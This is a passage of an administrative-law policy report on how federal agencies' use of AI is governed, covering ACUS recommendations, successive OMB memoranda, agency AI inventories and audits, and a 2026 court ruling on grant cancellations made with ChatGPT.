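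Judging by its footnotes, the framework chapter itself draws less on Lehr's work. For instance, Coglianese's advice on validation cites a 2017 ACUS recommendation about learning from regulatory experience. But the footnotes may understate Lehr's influence. When Coglianese and Lai repeat the point that software used only as an input is less likely to end up in court, they credit *Regulating by Robot*, which the 2020 report does not cite for that point. *Regulating by Robot* had also advised agencies in 2017 to judge each use individually, and the framework seems to be an attempt to explain how.

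### Statement #20

ACUS adopted Statement #20, "Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence", at a meeting on December 16 and 17, 2020. Mark Thomson and John Cooney, who both worked at ACUS, described its development in *Using Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Agencies*, published in The Regulatory Review. A committee of dozens of ACUS members, academics and people from the private sector met four times and considered several drafts. The committee drew on two commissioned reports, "Government by Algorithm" and Coglianese's framework. Coglianese (2021) also said in *algorithm versus algorithm*, at a Harvard seminar the following March, that his report had contributed to the Statement. The committee influenced his report too, since he thanks its members for their comments on it.

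ACUS relied on both commissioned reports, and each cites all three of Lehr's papers, so his work is indirectly connected to official advice. It is harder to say what the papers contributed to that advice.

The Statement covers nine topics. Six of them closely match headings in Coglianese's chapter on concerns about machine learning: expertise, data, cybersecurity, privacy, transparency and bias. The other three are how agencies obtain AI systems, how much authority they give those systems and how they oversee them. Coglianese cites Lehr under only two of the six headings, data and transparency. The data citations are about agencies building larger datasets, and the transparency citation is about new techniques for interpreting models. Even the match with Coglianese is weak evidence of borrowing, because scholars had been debating these concerns for years, as Thomson and Cooney point out.

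The transparency concern is that agencies will rely on tools they cannot adequately explain. In his commissioned report, Coglianese keeps to the position he took with Lehr, that a general explanation is usually enough, while Engstrom and colleagues say in theirs that this depends on the task. Both warn that people could game an enforcement tool if they knew too much about it, so an agency that wanted to limit disclosure about such a tool could rely on either report.

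In the section on decisional authority, ACUS warns that staff may give the software too much responsibility or trust it too readily, and that the public may object to a machine making certain decisions, according to the Regulatory Review essay. The section contains no test for when an agency has delegated too much to a machine. The warning about excessive trust is closer to the concern about automation bias in "Government by Algorithm", while the one about public reaction is closer to Coglianese, who cites research showing that people often distrust algorithms even when they are more accurate, and forgive their mistakes less readily than human ones.

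ACUS did not adopt Coglianese's method for weighing these risks. The Statement gives no guidance on how to balance them against efficiency or predictability. Thomson and Cooney call that balance a policy question for each agency. They say the committee avoided judging particular tools because such advice would soon be out of date. The Statement therefore lists concerns without the comparison with human performance that is central to Coglianese's report.

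ACUS's advice may have a deeper similarity to Lehr's work in that it assumes agencies can lawfully use AI, as Lehr and Coglianese had argued. Advice on how to use AI well makes sense only on that assumption. But nearly half the agencies in the 2019 survey had already used AI or experimented with it, and ACUS could have started from that fact without reading either article.

### From general advice to enforcement

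ACUS then issued recommendations on particular tasks: quality assurance in adjudication (2021-10), automated legal guidance for the public (2022-3) and the use of algorithmic tools to review existing rules (2023-3). The last defined an algorithmic tool as a computer-based process that uses rules or inferences from data to make or support decisions. This definition covers more than the machine learning in Lehr's papers. It would include a system like the one in Arkansas, where readable code written by a person caused the trouble.

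ACUS used the same definition in December 2024 in Recommendation 2024-5, *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024). Enforcement here means detecting, investigating and prosecuting violations of the laws an agency administers. Michael Karanicolas wrote the research report behind the recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement* (2025).

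ACUS tells agencies to consider whether a tool will make enforcement more efficient, accurate and consistent, and whether it will create bias, expose trade secrets or take too much authority away from staff. They should also ask whether their own decision-makers can understand and explain its output, and how it will affect the public's view of the agency's fairness. Agencies that go ahead should check the quality of the data, set up oversight and train staff to assess a result before relying on it. They should consult the people affected and give them a way to complain. ACUS also wants the council of agencies' chief AI officers to help agencies share what they learn.

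The most concrete advice is about disclosure. When an agency notifies a company of an action taken during an inspection or investigation, it should say whether an algorithmic tool "provided a meaningful basis" for that action. It should also list on its website the tools it meaningfully uses to look for violations, with information about the sources and nature of their data. Both recommendations apply only as far as existing law allows.

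Lehr and Coglianese thought a pipeline operator would have little legal basis to object to an inspection prompted by a risk score. Under the 2024 advice, an agency notifying the operator of such an inspection would say that the score had played a meaningful part in it. The operator could look up what kinds of data the model uses, but not necessarily how it weighs them, so the agency could still withhold details that would help someone avoid detection. Lehr and Coglianese did not think the law required this much disclosure, but they advised agencies to disclose more than the legal minimum.

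ACUS's Recommendation 2024-5 parallels Lehr's work but does not cite him. It cites both 2020 reports in a single footnote, as support for saying that AI has made some of its biggest inroads in enforcement. The cited page of Coglianese's report summarises work by Engstrom and Ho on this point, so citing it adds little independent support. That page also cites *Regulating by Robot*, but on weather forecasting and testing chemicals for toxicity. On protecting people's rights, ACUS relies much more visibly on White House documents, including the OMB memorandum on agency AI use then in force.

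ACUS cannot make agencies follow its advice. *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), the official notice that published Statement #20, states that ACUS's recommendations and statements "are not binding" and that the bodies they address will decide whether to implement them. Recommendation 2024-5 includes no request for agencies to report back, so complying with it would leave no central record. Outsiders can still use the advice as a standard. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has invoked ACUS's recommendations in commentary on how the federal government uses AI, but that is not evidence that an agency has followed them.

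## White House rules for agency AI use since 2020

An agency can disregard ACUS's advice, but it has to follow White House rules. The detailed duties are in memoranda from OMB. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, a 2025 law-review article, calls them "intermediate instruments", meaning tools that turn general principles into procedures officials can carry out. OMB states in the current memorandum that it creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a breach would need a claim under the Constitution, the APA or another statute. Lehr and Coglianese's legal analysis therefore still matters for anyone who goes to court.

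### From principles to minimum practices

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, on December 3, 2020, two weeks before ACUS adopted Statement #20. The order directed agencies to keep their use of AI lawful, accurate, understandable and regularly monitored, among other principles. Its most durable requirement was an inventory. Agencies had to list their current and planned uses of AI, except classified and sensitive ones, and share the list with the public as far as practicable, according to GovCDOIQ's *Federal AI Use Case Repository*. Engstrom and colleagues had no such list for their 2019 count.

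Congress wrote the inventory into law in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. A 2020 statute already required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and the 2022 act specified what OMB should consider when writing it. The act's text, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, lists two documents, neither of them from ACUS: Executive Order 13960 and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

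OMB issued that guidance in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*. Its strictest rules covered AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. By December 1, 2024, agencies had to apply minimum practices to such systems or stop using them, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. Agencies had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. If the system affected rights, they also had to look for disparities between demographic groups and tell people when AI had led to a decision against them. Those people could ask for a human to reconsider, and where practicable they could opt out of the AI.

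Some commenters on the draft wanted agencies to publish source code and training data. OMB refused in its reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), because existing laws limit what agencies may release. It also explained that the minimum practices add to agencies' duties under due process and the APA without replacing them.

### What is in force in December 2026

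Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. On April 3, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). A companion memorandum, M-25-22, replaced the Biden-era rules on buying AI. The title of Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* is fair with respect to administrative requirements. Agencies still need a chief AI officer, a public inventory and minimum practices, though those practices now apply to a single category called "high-impact AI". Protections for individuals changed more, because OMB dropped the general duty to notify people and the right to opt out.

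In December 2025 OMB issued M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which carries out Trump's order against "woke AI". Agencies that buy large language models must include contract terms requiring the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Two later presidential documents do not seem to have displaced these rules. In June 2026 Trump pressed national security agencies to move faster on AI (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*), but M-25-21 had never covered national security systems. On September 29 the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" along with an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super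 intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). That stance concerns the companies, not agencies' own use of AI. Federal auditors and personnel officials were still working with the high-impact category in August and September 2026.

### Where the rules ask for more than the law

Coglianese and Lehr wrote about the minimum an agency must do to survive a legal challenge. Most of the duties in M-25-21 go beyond that minimum:

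| Duty | High-impact AI under M-25-21 | The law, according to Coglianese and Lehr |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Required before deployment, reflecting expected real-world outcomes | Low error rates help an agency under *Mathews* |
| Impact assessment | Written, with a reviewer from outside the development team | The agency explains the objective, method and inputs |
| Human oversight | "Suitable" to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable | Officials keep control but need not decide every case |
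| Appeal | Timely human review "when appropriate" | Fair procedure, which may consist mostly of reviewing the whole system |
| Inventory | Public and updated at least once a year | Access to records, with exemptions |

The main difference between the two articles and M-25-21 is when an agency needs test results. In the articles, test results are evidence that a prudent agency would want if someone sued it. M-25-21 requires the agency to produce them before it switches the system on, and an official must sign to accept the remaining risk. The agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices.

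The current rules are weak on notice. OMB now requires it only in pilot programmes, so that people can opt in or out when possible. Everyone else can ask for a human review "when appropriate", but a claimant who does not know that software shaped a refusal has little reason to ask for one. ACUS's non-binding advice about enforcement tools now calls for more notice than OMB's binding rules.

An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a minimum practice for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, renew the finding every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must then publish a summary. A waiver doesn't change the agency's obligations under due process or the APA, so an agency that complies fully with M-25-21 could still lose in court.

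All of this depends on whether the system counts as high-impact, which is determined by whether its output is a "principal basis" for a decision. That test resembles Lehr and Coglianese's distinction between software that supports a decision and software that makes it, and has the same weakness. OMB presumes that AI used in pre-employment screening is high-impact. Yet in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

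Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 job applicants and a manager reads only the top 50 files. The manager makes every hire, but the ranking alone rules out the other 950 applicants. OMB anticipated something like this when it wrote that a use of AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it.

### No citations, and a few close parallels

M-24-10, M-25-21 and M-26-04 do not mention Lehr, Coglianese or ACUS, and they are not known to draw on any work that relies on Lehr's papers. This report therefore counts any resemblance between the memoranda and those papers only as a parallel.

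The closest parallel to Coglianese and Lehr's work is in a footnote to M-24-10. OMB wrote that when AI leads to an adverse decision, agencies need not explain perfectly how the system reached its conclusion, since that may be technically impossible. They should "characterize the general nature of such AI decisions" by describing the data, the system's design and the setting in which it operates. This is nearly Coglianese and Lehr's position on reasoned transparency, although OMB also wanted fuller explanations for riskier decisions. M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 in 2025 and contains nothing equivalent to the footnote.

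Another footnote told agencies to choose a target variable that they can measure reliably and that represents the outcome they really want. Lehr and Ohm had made the same point in discussing problem definition, the first of their eight stages. M-25-21 keeps this as a brief instruction to use target variables that "anticipate real-world outcomes".

A third parallel is with Coglianese's solo work. In a 2020 report for ACUS, he argued for measuring software against the people it would replace. Under M-24-10, agencies that could not quantify AI's benefits were to show that it suited the task better than the alternatives. Under M-25-21, they are to compare its expected benefits with existing agency processes. But commenters on the draft of M-24-10 also asked OMB to have agencies document AI's benefits relative to other options, and a budget office would probably think to compare alternatives without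 a law professor's suggestion.

In M-24-10, OMB referred agencies to other sources, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and an international standard on managing AI risk. These are more likely sources of the rules on testing and monitoring than articles about constitutional and administrative law. OMB's reply to comments does not identify the commenters, so readers cannot tell from it whether any scholar's submission made a difference. M-25-21 drops the reference to NIST and relies on statutes, executive orders and OMB's own earlier memoranda. The only visible link between OMB and ACUS is that ACUS cited OMB's rules in its 2024 recommendation on enforcement.

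### What the inventories and audits show

In the 2025 inventory, 56 agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, which describes this as more than double the previous year's total. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives a 2024 figure of 2,133, which would make the increase about 69 percent. Some of the increase reflects better reporting.

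Agencies classed 445 of the uses, or about 12 percent, as high-impact. The share was similar in 2024 under the old definitions, at roughly 13 percent, according to *AI in Action*, a federal summary of that year's inventory. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of the 445 (Government Executive, 2026). Examples include summaries of clinical data and a voice bot for call centres. The department's own list had 367 systems, according to Oliverio's *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026).

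AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) separately counts another 110 uses that fell into categories OMB presumes to be high-impact, but that agencies decided were not. Agencies made one such exemption for every four uses they accepted as high-impact. Some exemptions will be legitimate, since a benefits office can use a tool that doesn't influence who gets paid. But FedScoop found that agencies vary substantially in how much high-impact AI they disclose, which suggests that they may not all be applying the definition the same way.

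FedScoop also found that most listed uses were still in the pilot or pre-deployment phase. M-25-21 exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The full requirements may therefore apply to only a modest share of the inventoried uses.

The audits point to gaps in basic administration. In September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency needed an AI governance board, a strategy for generative AI and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). M-25-21 had given large agencies until July 2025 to convene such a board. Classification matters at the SBA because the agency backs loans, and OMB presumes that AI used to decide loan applications is high-impact.

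OMB's guidance has gaps as well. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, convened experts who identified ten privacy challenges in using AI. OMB's guidance fully addressed two of them and partly addressed the other eight, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*. In 2020, Coglianese relied on courts to strike down abuses of personal data, but better guidance on auditing might prevent some of those abuses.

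Human oversight may be the hardest duty for agencies to maintain. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts, as Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. Lehr and Coglianese's argument depends on officials keeping real control, which requires staff with enough time to check results and change the system when it fails.

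### Does the argument work for language models?

In 2017 Coglianese and Lehr had in mind an agency that writes an objective function for one purpose and trains a model on its own data. That is no longer the only common arrangement. According to GAO, generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, when they made up a quarter of all the AI uses those agencies reported. GAO also found in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that vendors had sometimes introduced AI capabilities to agencies that had set no specific requirements for them.

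A language model has an objective function too, but the vendor chooses it. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each word (strictly, each fragment of text) from the ones before it. For a text of T words, the training process minimises

−(1/T) × Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gives to the word that actually came next. Later stages reward answers that people or automated graders prefer. None of this refers to disability claims or grant applications. The agency's purpose comes in only when an official types an instruction, which may be vague and which another official may word differently.

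Coglianese and Lehr's nondelegation argument is weaker for language models. They reasoned that an algorithm's goal is more precise than the "intelligible principle" courts accept in statutes. A language model's training objective is precise, but it is not the agency's goal. The prompt may state the agency's goal, but not necessarily more precisely than the statute does. Their other argument, that software is an instrument whose output officials can reject, applies more easily to language models.

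A federal court took a similar view in May 2026. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), set up under Trump to cut spending, had used ChatGPT to search National Endowment for the Humanities grants for material related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The endowment cancelled more than 1,400 grants in April 2025. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations lacked statutory authority and violated the First Amendment and equal protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). She ordered the endowment to reinstate the grants and barred the government from reallocating the money, over $100 million, according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026).

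The government had argued that ChatGPT caused any discrimination between viewpoints. McMahon answered that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project", as quoted in MTSU's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*. Coglianese and Lehr compared algorithms to measuring instruments to show that agencies may use them, and the same comparison makes the agency answerable for the result. The equal protection ruling is also consistent with their argument, because they defended only agencies that act in good faith and do not frame the objective around a protected group.

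However, the case is a poor test of reason-giving, because the grounds that Bloomberg Government lists do not include the APA's requirement of a satisfactory explanation. A more accurate model would not have made the cancellations lawful, since the government had no authority to make them and the search itself was part of the constitutional problem.

Accuracy matters more when the purpose is lawful. Suppose an agency uses a language model to read 1,000 project reports and flag grants that have strayed from their approved purpose. Staff check every report by hand and find that 50 have. The model catches 40 of those, but it also flags 76 of the 950 sound projects. It is right about 914 reports, or 91 percent, yet 76 of the 116 projects it flagged were sound. If the agency ended every flagged grant, about two in three terminations would be mistakes, far above the error rates that courts have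 accepted under *Mathews*.

Officials who lack a model's code and training data can still run such a test, because M-25-21 allows them to query the system and study its answers. They would have to settle on the wording of the prompt first and repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model, because changing the prompt or the model could alter the results.

Giving reasons is harder with a purchased language model, because the agency may know little about the objective function or optimisation method, which Coglianese and Lehr expected it to disclose. Asking the model to explain its answer is no substitute, because the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer.

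M-26-04 helps only a little. It requires agencies to request a vendor's acceptable-use policy, summaries of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may ask for more, such as system prompts and bias test results, but OMB tells them to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The documents agencies obtain under it also mostly concern truthfulness and neutrality, so a court would learn little from them about why an agency refused a particular claim.

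The agency could still explain the prompt, the records it supplied, the test results and what staff did with the output. That would meet much of the 2017 standard if the agency kept the evidence. In August 2026 the National Archives advised that staff need not keep records of AI they use for "personal convenience", as Will (2026) reported in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. The exemption makes sense for tidying up an email. It would be a problem if an official used a chatbot to weigh the arguments for a new rule and treated the exchange as a personal convenience, because without the prompts and outputs a court would have only the official's account of how much the software contributed. Newhouse (2026) reports in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that critics already worry AI will make agencies' rules harder to explain and defend.
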